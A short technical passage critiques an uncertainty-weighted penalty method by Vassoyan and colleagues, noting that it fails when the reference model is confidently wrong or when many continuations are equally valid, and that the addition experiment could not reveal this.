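The method relies on the reference model being uncertain where it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong, the penalty stays at full strength, a limitation that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. Uncertainty can also mean that many continuations are equally good, as with the name of a character in a story. The weighting relaxes the penalty there too, so a policy could settle on one name with little penalty. The experiment used addition, which has one right answer and a fixed layout, so it could not have shown this problem.
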